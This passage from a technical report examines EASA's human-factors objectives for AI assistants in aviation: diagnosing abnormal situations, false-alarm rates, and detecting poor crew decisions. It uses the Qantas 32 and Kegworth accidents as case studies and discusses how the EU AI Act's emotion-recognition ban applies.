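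A larger trial of FOCUS could apply these measures by having some pilots fly with the assistant and others without it, and freezing the simulator 20 seconds after the lightning strike. The experimenters would then ask each pilot for the speed, the altitude and which automation was still working, and compare the answers with the system's log of what the pilot had seen.

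## Detecting abnormal situations and diagnosing their cause

After the lightning hit, FOCUS could direct a pilot's gaze back to a neglected instrument, but it did not diagnose what the lightning had disabled. Objective HF-06 covers such diagnosis in complex abnormal situations. EASA counts system failures, lost input data, extreme weather, unforeseen airspace closures and strikes as abnormal.

Finding out what is wrong (diagnosis) is usually harder than noticing that something is wrong (detection), because one failure can produce many symptoms and different failures can produce the same symptom.

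### The five steps of HF-06

The anticipated means of compliance divides the objective into five steps. The middle column of the table extends EASA's example of an AI system that gives clearances to aircraft by radio and loses its transmitter. The right column is an invented case of an airliner with a fuel leak.

| Step | AI controller with a dead transmitter | Airliner with a fuel leak |
|---|---|---|
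| Identify the problem | Clearances are not reaching the aircraft | Fuel is disappearing faster than the engines burn it |
| Share the diagnosis | Alert the human controller and log the fault for technicians | Alert the pilots and log the fault for technicians |
| Identify the root cause | The transmitter has failed; the AI software is working | A fuel line near the right engine is leaking; the gauges are working |
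| Describe a resolution strategy | Switch to a backup transmitter or hand the radio to the human controller | Keep fuel from the left tanks away from the leak, and divert |
| State the consequences | The human controller must speak to every aircraft and has less time to plan | The aircraft has less range and may have to land on one engine |

The same symptom can call for opposite actions depending on its root cause. In August 2001, the crew of Air Transat flight 236, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, saw that one side of the aircraft held less fuel than the other. They treated this as an ordinary imbalance and opened the crossfeed valve, which sent fuel from the good side to the leaking engine. Both engines ran out of fuel, and the pilots glided to a landing in the Azores.

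EASA puts sharing the diagnosis before finding the root cause. That order makes sense when time is short. A controller, for example, needs to know immediately that nobody can hear the clearances but can learn why later. But an early guess can fix the crew's attention on the wrong cause, so the system should mark a diagnosis as provisional until it has ruled out the main alternatives. EASA also wants the diagnosis at a level that lets the user act. "Fuel leak likely on the right, keep crossfeed closed" is more useful for that than "fuel quantity disagreement".

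### The whole situation or the system's own faults

Much of the means of compliance for HF-06 concerns the AI system's own health, although the objective reads as a requirement to diagnose the whole situation. In the first step, the system should determine which of its functions is compromised, and whether it has stopped working, is producing inappropriate output or is relying on unreliable information. The suggested resolutions include withdrawing the AI service, suspending the task allocation scheme and restarting a service with an emergency checklist. The consequences are mainly what the user loses when the AI system goes out of service, including losses the user may not have thought of.

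EASA also limits diagnosis to the system's current task allocation pattern, because it does not want applicants to build an all-encompassing system. Yet it expects the system to help users through abnormal operations in general, and no self-test could detect a storm or an airspace closure. An applicant could therefore offer a good self-test as compliance with HF-06 while the authority expected the system to diagnose the aircraft's problems. They should agree on the scope at the start of the project. The ambiguity is in the 2024 wording, and EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 does not indicate whether the new draft resolves it.

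For the system's own faults, a certifier should ask for fault-injection tests. Engineers would deliberately stop the software, freeze a data feed and supply plausible but wrong values, then measure how often and how quickly the user learns of each fault. A system that has stopped cannot report its own failure, so separate equipment has to do it. One solution is a watchdog timer, which alerts the user if a signal due every second fails to arrive. Inappropriate output is harder to catch, because a model may give a wrong answer with as much confidence as a right one. The certifier should ask what independent calculation or sensor would reveal the error.

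The AI software depends on a radio transmitter outside it. The applicant should list every external service the system relies on and show how the system would detect the loss of each one. To detect a transmitter failure, a separate receiver could monitor the system's own transmissions, and missing readbacks from several aircraft would be further evidence.

A claim that a system can diagnose the whole situation needs much broader evidence. The test scenarios should include single faults, combinations of faults, harmless anomalies and faults that the developers left out of the training data, although no practical set can cover every combination. Evaluators would record how often the system ranks the true cause first, how often it ranks it in the top three, and whether it reports the cause as unknown when none of its candidates fits.

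The certifier also needs to know what crews do with the diagnosis. An aircraft's safety assessment often assumes that pilots will recognise a failure and respond correctly. FlightGlobal reports that EASA has proposed a structured method for validating such assumptions, which covers the thinking involved in recognising and diagnosing a failure. The same method would suit an AI partner, since a correct diagnosis does not make the flight safer if pilots misunderstand it or receive it too late. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA also suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and whether the human role in those conditions is realistic.

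### Methods of detection and diagnosis

The simplest detection method is a limit check, which compares one measurement with a fixed threshold. An aircraft might alert the crew when oil pressure falls below a minimum or the fuel in a tank drops below 2,000 kilograms. Limit checks are fast and easy to verify, and they work well when a single value is dangerous in itself. They miss faults that leave every value within its limits, and they often detect slow faults late.

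Model-based diagnosis compares measurements with what a model of the working aircraft predicts. For fuel, the model can be one line of arithmetic:

missing fuel = fuel at departure − fuel burned − fuel remaining

Suppose an airliner leaves with 40,000 kg of fuel. After three hours, the flow meters show that the engines have burned 18,000 kg, but the gauges show 20,500 kg remaining, so 1,500 kg is missing. If 1,000 kg was missing an hour earlier and 500 kg an hour before that, the aircraft is probably leaking 500 kg an hour. A constant gap would suggest a gauge with a fixed error or a wrong fuel figure at departure. If normal measurement errors can total 400 kg, comparing the meters with the gauges can detect this leak after about 48 minutes. The 2,000 kg low-fuel check would respond nearly six hours into the flight.

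A larger model has many such equations, and each possible fault disturbs a different set of them. The diagnostic program looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain all the readings. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter formalized this idea in 1987. The method can give reasons for its diagnosis and can diagnose a fault that has never happened before, but it cannot find a cause outside the model. In the fuel example, a leak downstream of a flow meter would leave the sum unchanged, because the meter counts the leaked fuel as burned.

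Preferring the diagnosis with the fewest faults can also mislead. One broken sensor is normally a simpler explanation than two, but ice can affect two at once. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air, froze in nearly the same position after it left Bilbao. The flight control computers relied on the two that agreed rather than the third, which was working, and the aircraft descended about 4,000 feet without a command from the pilots.

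Developers can train a model to detect anomalies using recordings of normal flights, without writing equations for every part of the aircraft. Often the model learns to compress the measurements and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alert. This can reveal an unusual combination of readings even if each is within limits, such as high oil temperature with high oil pressure. Oil thins as it heats up, so its pressure normally falls. But the alert does not identify the cause, and there are few recordings of serious faults from which a model could learn to do so. The model may also flag a safe but unusual approach to a mountain airport, and it may miss a fault that was present in its training data.

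Monitoring the operational design domain checks only whether the AI component is operating in the conditions its developers built and tested it for. A camera-based obstacle detector, for example, might have limits for rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. EASA's objective EXP-19 requires that the user receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. Under EXP-18, training must include procedures for responding to the monitor and to low confidence in the output. This monitoring can detect heavy snow that the developers never tested for, but it can't detect a wrong output on a clear day. It can also miss an untested combination, such as low sun on a wet taxiway, if each condition is acceptable on its own. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that AI systems at the edge of their domain may offer "made-up solutions" without telling the user.

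Nagarro, a software company, describes a system that uses a language model to help aircraft engineers diagnose faults from manuals. The system splits the manuals into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an engineer describes a fault, the system converts the description in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers. The language model then writes an answer from those passages. The engineer can narrow the diagnosis with follow-up questions or pass the case to a specialist.

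A system that searches documents and uses a language model to write the answer can match a vague symptom to the right page even when the wording differs. It can detect problems in the aircraft only if other equipment supplies live data, and it works poorly for faults that no document covers. The search may also retrieve a procedure for a different version of the aircraft, or the language model may leave out a condition from the right one. An authority should therefore test the search and the written answer separately.

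An AI partner would probably combine these methods. For example, it could use the fuel equation to detect the leak and suggest its location, and a language model to find the procedure and explain it to the crew.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. This would happen, for example, if a fault occurred in 1 of every 10,000 flight hours and the detector caught 99% of cases but gave a false alarm in 0.1% of the hours without a fault.

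In a million flight hours there would be 100 faults, and the detector would catch 99 of them. The other 999,900 hours would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms would be real, or about 9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

P(fault given alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

| Faults detected | Hours with a false alarm | Real alarms per million hours | False alarms per million hours | Share of alarms that are real |
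|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would raise the share of alarms that are real to about half, while catching every fault would hardly change it. But developers usually reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, which makes it miss more faults.

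An alarm with a 9% chance of being real can still be useful. The chance of a fault was 0.01% before the alarm, so it is now about 900 times higher. That justifies checking the fuel figures but not shutting down an engine. The certifier should compare the action required after an alert with the chance that the alert is right.

Applicants should report false alarms per flight hour, added up across all the faults that the system monitors. A detector that makes a decision every second and has a false alarm rate of 0.1% per decision would produce 3.6 false alarms an hour. To achieve 0.1% per hour, it would need a rate of about one in 3.6 million decisions. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get a false alarm about every 17 months with one detector, and about 35 a year with 50 detectors.

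A second check can help greatly if its errors are independent of the first check's. If it had the same error rates as the first, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms in the example and about one of the 1,000 false ones, so 99% of confirmed alarms would be real. But two checks that use the same faulty sensor could make the same mistake. If the second check repeated 30% of the false alarms, only about a quarter of confirmed alarms would be real.

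### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Researchers distinguish between compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, assuming that all is well when no alarm sounds. False alarms mainly reduce compliance. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, participants did another task while responding to alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms. If pilots did the same with the detector above, they would ignore about ten of every eleven alarms, including most of the real ones unless they could tell real alarms from false ones. This estimate is an extrapolation well beyond the range tested, and pilots have more training and more at stake than the participants did.

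Experienced operators can keep responding to real alerts even when many alerts are false. In a 2009 paper, Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close, at five American air traffic control centres. About 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts without a response, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that these controllers neglected real alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. They could see the traffic on radar and judge the alert for themselves, which a pilot could not easily do with an AI diagnosis of a hidden electrical fault. The system should therefore display the readings behind its diagnosis so that the pilot can check it.

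Faults that automation misses are harmful when people have stopped checking for themselves. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants flew a simple simulation and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability varied, they caught about four-fifths. They also monitored well when engine monitoring was their only task, so the problem came from combining automation of constant reliability with other work, which is normal on a flight deck.

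Wickens and Dixon reviewed 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic automation in 2007 and estimated that people generally did worse with the aid than without it once its reliability fell below about 70%. Certifiers should not use this figure as a pass mark, because faults are far more common in laboratory experiments than in flight, and the same overall reliability can therefore produce a very different mix of true and false alarms. The detector in the example is correct in about 99.9% of flight hours, but 91% of its alarms are false.

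Simulator trials have a related weakness because pilots who know they are being tested expect something to fail. They may respond to an alarm that they would dismiss after a year of false ones. An applicant could partly correct for this by running long sessions with a realistic proportion of false alarms before a real fault, and by including a fault that the system misses.

### Qantas 32: one cause and dozens of messages

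On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 operating as Qantas flight 32 was climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore when one of its four engines burst. ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigators, traces the failure to an oil pipe whose wall was too thin on one side. The pipe cracked and leaked oil, which caught fire. A turbine disc then separated from its shaft, sped up and broke apart. Its fragments damaged the aircraft's structure and many of its systems.

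The A380's electronic monitoring system, ECAM, displays failures in order of priority with a procedure for each. David Evans, a check captain on QF32, later told the Royal Aeronautical Society that 43 messages appeared in the first minute. They concerned hydraulics, electrical power, flight controls, brakes, fuel and other systems. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* reports that the crew decided to hold near Singapore at their current altitude while they worked through the procedures, which took 50 minutes. Five pilots were on the flight deck, the usual three and two check captains. The aircraft landed safely, and nobody was hurt.

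Most of these messages described real damage, so a lower false alarm rate would not have helped much. The crew needed to know how the failures were related, but ECAM ranked messages by urgency rather than cause. A diagnostic system could have put the burst engine at the top, grouped the failures that fragments in the left wing could explain, and listed the rest separately. To do this, it would need a map of the pipes and wires near each engine as well as a list of faults.

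The cause also affected which procedures were safe. Some messages called for moving fuel between tanks, but the crew decided not to transfer any more fuel because they did not trust the damaged fuel system. A fuel imbalance on its own is a reason to transfer fuel, but after an engine has thrown metal through the wing, the imbalance may be a sign of a leak, as the imbalance on the Air Transat flight was. An AI partner that treated each message separately could have recommended the wrong action dozens of times.

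HF-06's limit on scope is a problem for diagnosis because a system whose allocation pattern covered only fuel might correctly report an imbalance but never connect it with the engine. An authority could limit the AI system's actions to its allocation pattern while letting it read data from other systems for diagnosis.

The flight also illustrates the final step of HF-06, which is to state the consequences. The crew's landing performance software at first gave no result for the damaged aircraft. The runway was dry, so the crew removed the entries for a wet runway, and the software then calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare. After landing, they could not shut down the engine next to the failed one. A clear account of how the aircraft would fly, stop and shut down would have been more useful to them than a list of broken parts.

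Grouping messages by cause could hide an unrelated failure if the system chooses the wrong cause. Designers should therefore keep every urgent message visible, let the crew open the full list, and have the system revise its ranking as new evidence arrives. A test based on Qantas 32 should add a fault that the engine failure did not cause and check whether the crew still finds it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board raised the same issue in 2019, after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It found that Boeing's safety assessment had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended design standards for diagnostic tools that would make failure indications clearer and better prioritised.

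### Lufthansa's troubleshooting assistant and recent trials

Lufthansa Group has investigated a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model under an innovation partnership with EASA, the same type of arrangement as Boeing's. EASA (2025) scheduled a presentation of it by Martin Ricklin, Marcel Bauer and Urszula Szamotulska at its AI Days conference on 28 August 2025. In a statement a week later, EASA (2025) confirmed that the presentation took place but gave no accuracy figures or other results.

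The assistant is probably for maintenance staff rather than pilots in flight, since Waller lists troubleshooting support under aircraft maintenance. Lufthansa companies have several related tools, and it is unclear which of them, if any, is the one in the EASA project:

- Lufthansa Industry Solutions' *High legal certainty when using AI in maintenance* (2024) describes an AI Maintenance Assistant that Lufthansa uses. It works with text, images and video. The testing company TÜV SÜD and the risk firm Calvin Risk assessed it against quality and regulatory criteria, but the announcement does not give the share of faults it diagnoses correctly.
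- Nagarro's assistant serves engineers at five airlines for a client it describes as Germany's largest airline, which fits Lufthansa.
- Lufthansa Technik has a tool that helps engineers find defects that keep returning, and it plans to have the tool generate troubleshooting recommendations automatically.
- Lufthansa Group describes a prototype for pilots, the Future Quick Reference Handbook. It combines a GPT model with data from the airline group and the aircraft's manufacturer, and pilots can use it by voice or chat.

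The pilots' handbook is closest to HF-06 because it gives support relevant to the situation. But crews need more than help finding a procedure. On Qantas 32, the crew already had a procedure for each message and had to decide which ones still made sense.

Maintenance is an easier place to start because technicians can usually inspect the part and run a test before the aircraft flies again. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that tools used by approved organisations may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If staff rely on an output without that check, the tool should meet requirements proportionate to the risk. Reading only the manual passage that the assistant selected should not count as independent verification of the diagnosis, because the technician can confirm that the assistant quoted the passage correctly but not that it was the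 right passage.

Cockpit tests have so far concentrated on other capabilities. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) describes a simulator study in which 21 commercial pilots each flew three situations with AIR-DA, an assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing, and three without it. AIR-DA helped with clearances, decisions in cruise and preparations for landing. The researchers recorded eye movements, decisions, workload, situation awareness and trust, but did not measure whether AIR-DA could diagnose a fault. They were still analysing the results in November 2025.

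In air traffic control, AI is promising for forecasts in normal circumstances but needs further research before it can manage abnormal situations, according to CORDIS's *Fundamental Science and Outreach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Aviation*, a European research call. It calls for methods that compare reality with expectations and identify early signs of a deviation. Industry interest is also growing. Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026, and the first targets are documentation and pilot assistance, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*.

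A trial of HF-06 could use AIR-DA's design with different scenarios. Each crew would face a fuel leak, a faulty fuel gauge and a burst engine with many secondary failures, sometimes with the assistant and sometimes without it. In some runs the assistant would give a wrong diagnosis. The researchers would measure how long crews took to find the true cause, whether they chose a safe procedure, and how often they followed the assistant when it was wrong.

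## Judging the operator's own decisions

Sometimes the crew misdiagnoses a problem, or diagnoses it correctly but chooses a bad plan. Two of EASA's objectives require the AI system to notice such mistakes. HF-05 covers suboptimal strategies in complex but normal operations, and HF-07 covers poor decisions when time is critical.

HF-05 addresses cognitive tunnelling, in which a busy or stressed person fixes on one solution and has no capacity left to consider others. EASA notes that ordinary goals, such as saving fuel during a descent or reducing contrails in busy airspace, can contribute to this. HF-07 applies to take-off, landing and emergencies. In air traffic control, it applies to the morning and evening peaks and to any situation that needs an immediate manoeuvre.

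Both objectives may have changed since 2024. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* summarises the human-centred design rules in NPA 2025-07. The summary includes error management but no duty to detect poor decisions. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 mentions neither objective.

### Inferring the plan and predicting its outcome

The system has to infer what the user intends, predict the result, compare it with the alternatives and decide whether the difference justifies an interruption.

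Suppose an airliner is 12,000 feet above its destination when the controller offers a shortcut that leaves 32 nautical miles to the runway. A jet typically needs about three nautical miles to lose 1,000 feet, so it would normally need 36 to descend, plus about five to slow down. The pilot accepts the shortcut. This is a mistake only if the pilot hasn't noticed that the aircraft is too high. The pilot may instead intend to descend more steeply with the airbrakes or ask for extra distance later.

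From past flights, the system gives these explanations probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The pilot then extends the airbrakes. If pilots do that at this point 90% of the time under the first explanation, 30% under the second and 10% under the third, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(not noticed given airbrakes) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.036

The probability of a mistake has dropped from 20% to 3.6% because of one lever. This result depends on whose flights the percentages came from, so the system could misread crews whose airline teaches a different technique.

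In 1998, Strohal and Onken described how CAMA, a military assistant that followed CASSY, tried to distinguish pilots' errors from deliberate changes of plan. If a system mistakes a deliberate change for an error, it interrupts needlessly, perhaps in the middle of the pilot's own calculation. If it mistakes an error for a deliberate change, it gives no warning, and a pilot who is used to warnings may take the silence as agreement. When two explanations are about equally likely, it is safer for the system to ask briefly what the pilot intends than to criticize a plan the pilot may not have.

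The prediction also has to allow for what the user will do next. EASA points out that a single decision usually doesn't need to be perfect, because people correct it with later ones when they have time. A pilot who is still too high 15 miles out will usually ask for more distance or abandon the approach. A system that assumed the pilot would continue the approach unchanged would predict many accidents that never happen.

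EASA wants the system to compare solutions by their effect on such things as time, workload, distance flown and time at the preferred altitude. For HF-07, it also suggests comparing risks. Here is an invented comparison for the descent:

| | Shortcut with airbrakes | Longer route |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 32 nautical miles | 42 nautical miles |
| Time without a go-around | 9 minutes | 12 minutes |
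| Pilot's workload | High | Moderate |
| Chance of a go-around | 8% | 2% |

If a go-around adds 15 minutes, the shortcut takes 10.2 minutes on average and the longer route 12.3. The shortcut is still faster, but it involves more work and a higher chance of a go-around. Which route is better depends on how tired the crew is and how much fuel they have. If a system combined everything into one score, the crew would not see how it weighed these factors. It would be better to rule out any option that breaks a safety limit and then compare the rest item by item.

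EASA's means of compliance for HF-05 has the system propose an alternative whenever its solution differs from the user's, and it sets no minimum difference. Read literally, this would have the system interrupt a pilot even if its alternative saved only two minutes. The applicant therefore has to set a minimum and justify it.

Some decisions are easier to judge because the industry already has a standard for them. Airlines require an approach to be stable by a certain height, often 1,000 feet, with speed, descent rate and configuration within limits. SafeTeam's *Human Factors Design Principles for a Stabilised Approach Digital Assistant* covers an assistant for this task and draws on interviews, workshops and a task analysis. Such an assistant can compare the approach with published limits, so it doesn't need its own criteria for a good decision.

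### What counts as a poor decision

EASA says that "any decision can only be judged in terms of the information available" to the user and the goals the user has to balance, and it gives no fixed definition of a poor decision. For example, a pilot who prepares to land on a runway listed as dry in the latest report has not made a poor decision just because a storm flooded the runway a minute ago.

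This is a fair way to judge people but a bad trigger for an alert. If the system has received news of the flooding and the pilot has not, it should speak up, even though by EASA's test there is no poor decision to detect. The rest of the means of compliance seems to accept this, since it has the system search for a better option using its own situation representation. An applicant should keep the two questions apart:

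| Case | Poor decision by EASA's test? | Would an alert help? |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot prepares to land on a flooded runway, and only the system has the new report | No | Yes |
| The pilot reads the report and does not check the landing distance | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot skips the same check, and the runway turns out to be long enough | Yes | Yes, before landing |
| The pilot makes every check, and a gust that nobody could predict forces a go-around | No | No |

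The third case is the easiest to label wrongly, because nothing bad happened. Developers need experts to label examples of good and poor decisions for training and testing, and the experts usually know how each flight ended. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew the outcome of an event thought it had been more predictable than people who did not know it did, an effect called hindsight bias.

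A bad outcome also makes experts judge the decision more harshly. In a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 112 anaesthetists judged the care in 21 medical cases. When the researchers changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

Labels taken from accident reports would have the same problem. A model trained on them might learn to flag decisions that preceded crashes but not the same decisions when they preceded safe landings. The applicant can reduce this bias by stopping each recording at the moment of decision, hiding the outcome and giving the raters only what the crew could see and hear. The examples should include plenty of uneventful flights. If six of ten raters call a decision poor, the label should be 60%, because a majority vote would hide the disagreement.

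### When to interrupt

A simple rule can connect the probability of a bad plan to the decision to speak. Let p be the probability that the plan is bad, C the cost of a needless interruption and L the loss that an interruption would avoid. Silence costs p × L on average, and speaking costs (1 − p) × C. The system should therefore speak if:

p > C / (C + L)

With C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. In the descent example, the system would speak before the pilot extended the airbrakes, when the probability of a mistake was 20%, and stay silent afterwards, when that probability had fallen to 3.6%.

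| Situation (illustrative values) | C | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly inefficient route in cruise | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Descent that may be too steep | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| The same descent during a radio call | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Shutting down an engine | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

L includes only the loss that a warning would prevent. If crews acted on half the warnings, L in the second row would fall from 20 to 10 and the threshold would rise to 9.1%.

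A low threshold produces many needless interruptions. When p is 4.8%, the plan is sound 20 times out of 21. Since people respond less to alarms that are mostly false, C has to include the weaker response to the next warning as well as the seconds lost. The designer could also use a less disruptive signal first. If C for a small marker on a display is a tenth of C for a spoken warning, the marker's threshold in the second row is only 0.5%.

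The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 50 of every 1,000 plans rated at 5% are bad. If only 10 are, the system is interrupting people over plans whose actual risk is well below its threshold. An authority should ask for predicted and actual rates to be compared separately for routine and time-critical decisions, because a model can be well calibrated overall and badly wrong in emergencies.

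There is also a condition about time:

time left > time to hear + time to understand + time to act

The time left ends at the last moment when acting would still help, which may be long before any accident. If a pilot needs four seconds to hear a message, eight to understand it and five to act, the system has to start giving the message at least 17 seconds before that moment. Waiting for more evidence improves the estimate of p but uses up this time.

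EASA wants the system to give the user enough time to act, so it must detect the problem early. If there is no time left to compare alternatives, a short command may still work. Existing ground-proximity systems, for example, issue a "pull up" command with no explanation.

### What a useful check at Kegworth would have needed to know

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 from London to Belfast was climbing through 28,300 feet when a fan blade broke in the left engine. The aircraft shook, and the pilots smelled burning. According to *Boeing 737-400*, an accident summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the crew believed that the right engine had failed and shut it down. The damaged left engine lost thrust 2.4 nautical miles from the runway at East Midlands Airport, and the aircraft crashed near the village of Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

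The instruments showed vibration on the left engine at the top of the scale, five units, and below one on the right engine. The left engine's exhaust was about 100°C hotter, and its fuel flow was fluctuating. But no alert sounded, and the captain said later that the instruments had given him no indication of the source of the problem. When he asked which engine it was, the first officer answered, "It's the lef...it's the right one." About 19 seconds after the failure, the captain told him to throttle it back.

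The first officer disengaged the autothrottle to reduce the right engine's thrust by hand. Disengaging it probably stopped the left engine from surging, and the shuddering ended just as the right throttle closed. Both pilots took that as proof that they had found the faulty engine.

A system that monitored only the crew's speech would have missed the captain's choice, because his orders to throttle back and later to shut down did not name an engine. It would have needed the lever positions and the engine readings from before the throttle moved, since the engines were harder to compare once they were at different settings. It would also have needed to account for the possibility that disengaging the autothrottle had ended the shuddering, or it might have reached the same conclusion as the pilots.

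Whether the decision was poor by EASA's test depends on what "available" means. The correct readings were available on the displays. But if the word covers only what the captain had taken in, his decision is easier to defend, because he was relying on a colleague who seemed to have read the instruments. Test labels should record both what the displays showed and what the crew noticed.

The system should also have treated throttling back an engine differently from shutting one down. Throttling back one engine and then the other is a sensible way to find a fault, and the crew can reverse it in seconds, but a shutdown is much harder to reverse. With the values in the table, even a 1% chance of choosing the wrong engine would justify a check before the shutdown. The delay could be dangerous if the engine were on fire, which is why C is 10 in that row, but the crew had no fire warning.

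If the system needed 10 seconds to detect the mismatch and the crew needed 17 to respond, a warning would have come too late to stop the first throttle movement. The crew did not shut the engine down until two minutes and seven seconds after the failure, so the warning could still have prevented the shutdown with 100 seconds to spare.

A later warning could still have helped. About 15 minutes after the failure, the captain increased power on the left engine to level off, and its vibration returned to the maximum. The engine lost thrust three minutes and 46 seconds later. The FAA notes that an in-flight start can take up to three minutes, so the crew would have had about 46 seconds to hear the warning, understand it and begin a restart.

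The best moment to raise the doubt was probably earlier, seven minutes and 23 seconds after the failure, when the captain began to review what had happened and asked what indications they had actually had. Messages from air traffic control cut the discussion short. Answering his question then would hardly have interrupted him, so C would have been close to zero. An assistant should therefore store any unresolved doubt and present it when the crew asks.

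The accident investigators thought that the crew would probably not have made the error if the vibration indicator had included a visual warning of which engine was affected. An applicant should therefore compare its AI system with a simpler alert like that, as well as with no assistance. The AI system might have an advantage because it could connect the fault with the lever that the pilot is about to move.

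Better training is another alternative. The FAA cites a 1993 industry report that attributed about three accidents a year worldwide to crews responding wrongly to engine malfunctions. A 1998 follow-up study attributed these errors to simulators that misrepresented such malfunctions and to a lack of training in recognising them.

An assistant can also make this kind of error worse. In December 1994, a momentary indication led the captain of a Jetstream 3100 approaching Raleigh-Durham to assume wrongly that an engine had failed, and the aircraft crashed. An assistant that relied on the same indication could have supported his wrong diagnosis. According to 120magl, NPA 2025-07 excludes systems with the potential for catastrophic failure. The maker of an assistant that advises on engine shutdowns would presumably have to show that crews would catch its wrong advice in time.

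The crash of a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 in South Korea in December 2024, which killed 179 people, may have involved a different error. Arab News' *Jeju Air crash families denounce report blaming pilot error* describes an interim finding that the pilot called for shutting down the right engine, but the flight data recorder showed the left one had been shut down. Chen's *Jeju Air Pilots Shut Off Wrong Engine Before Fatal Crash, Probe Says* reports that the left engine still had enough thrust for flight. The victims' families and the airline's pilots' union objected to the findings.

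If the finding is correct, the pilot's words did not match the crew's action. A system that inferred the plan from speech alone would have evaluated shutting down the right engine while the crew shut down the left. A system that compared the two could have reported the mismatch without knowing which engine was healthier, which makes this check much easier than the one at Kegworth.

### Voice stress and other signs of time pressure

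EASA suggests that the system could recognise a time-critical situation from the phase of flight, how often the user interacts with the system, or stress in the user's voice. It also suggests that voice stress could reveal that the user is deciding too quickly. These are examples, so an applicant can leave out voice analysis.

The phase of flight is the easiest to determine, but it would not have been enough at Kegworth, where the emergency began in the climb without an alert. The rate of interaction is ambiguous. During the descent, the first officer spent two minutes trying to programme the flight management system, but a pilot who is working well could produce the same burst of key presses, and a pilot fixed on one problem may press nothing.

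Voices change under mental load. In 2011, Huttunen and colleagues published a study of 13 military pilots in a simulator, with an instructor rating the mental load in each phase of the flight. As the load increased, the average pitch of the pilots' voices rose by 7 hertz and their loudness by 1 decibel. In the most intensive phases, the increases were 12 hertz and 1.5 decibels. These effects are real but small, since a man's voice is typically around 100 to 120 hertz and its pitch varies by more than these increases within a sentence. A detector would need a baseline for each pilot and would have to allow for cockpit noise, which also makes people speak louder.

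The study measured load rather than the quality of decisions. People often decide well under heavy load and can be wrong when calm. The Kegworth crew became more confident after shutting down the wrong engine, so a stress detector might have indicated that the situation was improving.

Even a fairly good cue would add little by itself. Suppose that 1% of urgent decisions are poor, and that a detector finds stress in 60% of the poor ones and 30% of the good ones. After a positive result, the chance of a poor decision is:

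(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.02

That is twice the original probability but still less than half the 4.8% threshold. Stress may be more useful for estimating how much an interruption would disrupt the user and how long they would need to understand it. A system that detected high load could hold back minor suggestions and give important warnings earlier.

Other researchers use body signals instead of the voice. *Report on the methodology of Human factors countermeasures for HMI and UX* (2025), from a project on air traffic control, uses brain activity and skin conductance to measure stress and mental load. These sensors may give a more continuous signal than speech, which is unavailable when the controller is silent. But they still measure the controller's state, not whether the decision is right.

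### The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Flight decks and control rooms are workplaces, so a voice-stress detector could fall under the ban.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the voice. Recital 18 excludes systems that detect physical states such as pain and fatigue, including those that detect fatigue in professional pilots to prevent accidents. It does not specify whether stress is an emotion or a physical state. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban, the safety exception covers only the protection of life and health and does not permit general monitoring of stress at work.

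A detector used only during operations, and only to help prevent accidents, has a good case for the exception. The case would be much weaker if the airline also used the scores to compare pilots or decide on promotions. The applicant should design the system to prevent these other uses, for example by processing pilots' voices on board and keeping the scores from the airline.

The ban might not apply to aviation at all. Under Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024, only a few provisions apply to high-risk systems in the sectors of Annex I, Section B, and the ban is not one of them. However, that section's entry for the aviation Basic Regulation refers to unmanned aircraft, so this exemption may not cover a crewed airliner or a control room. An applicant would be safer assuming that the ban applies and documenting why the safety exception covers its system.

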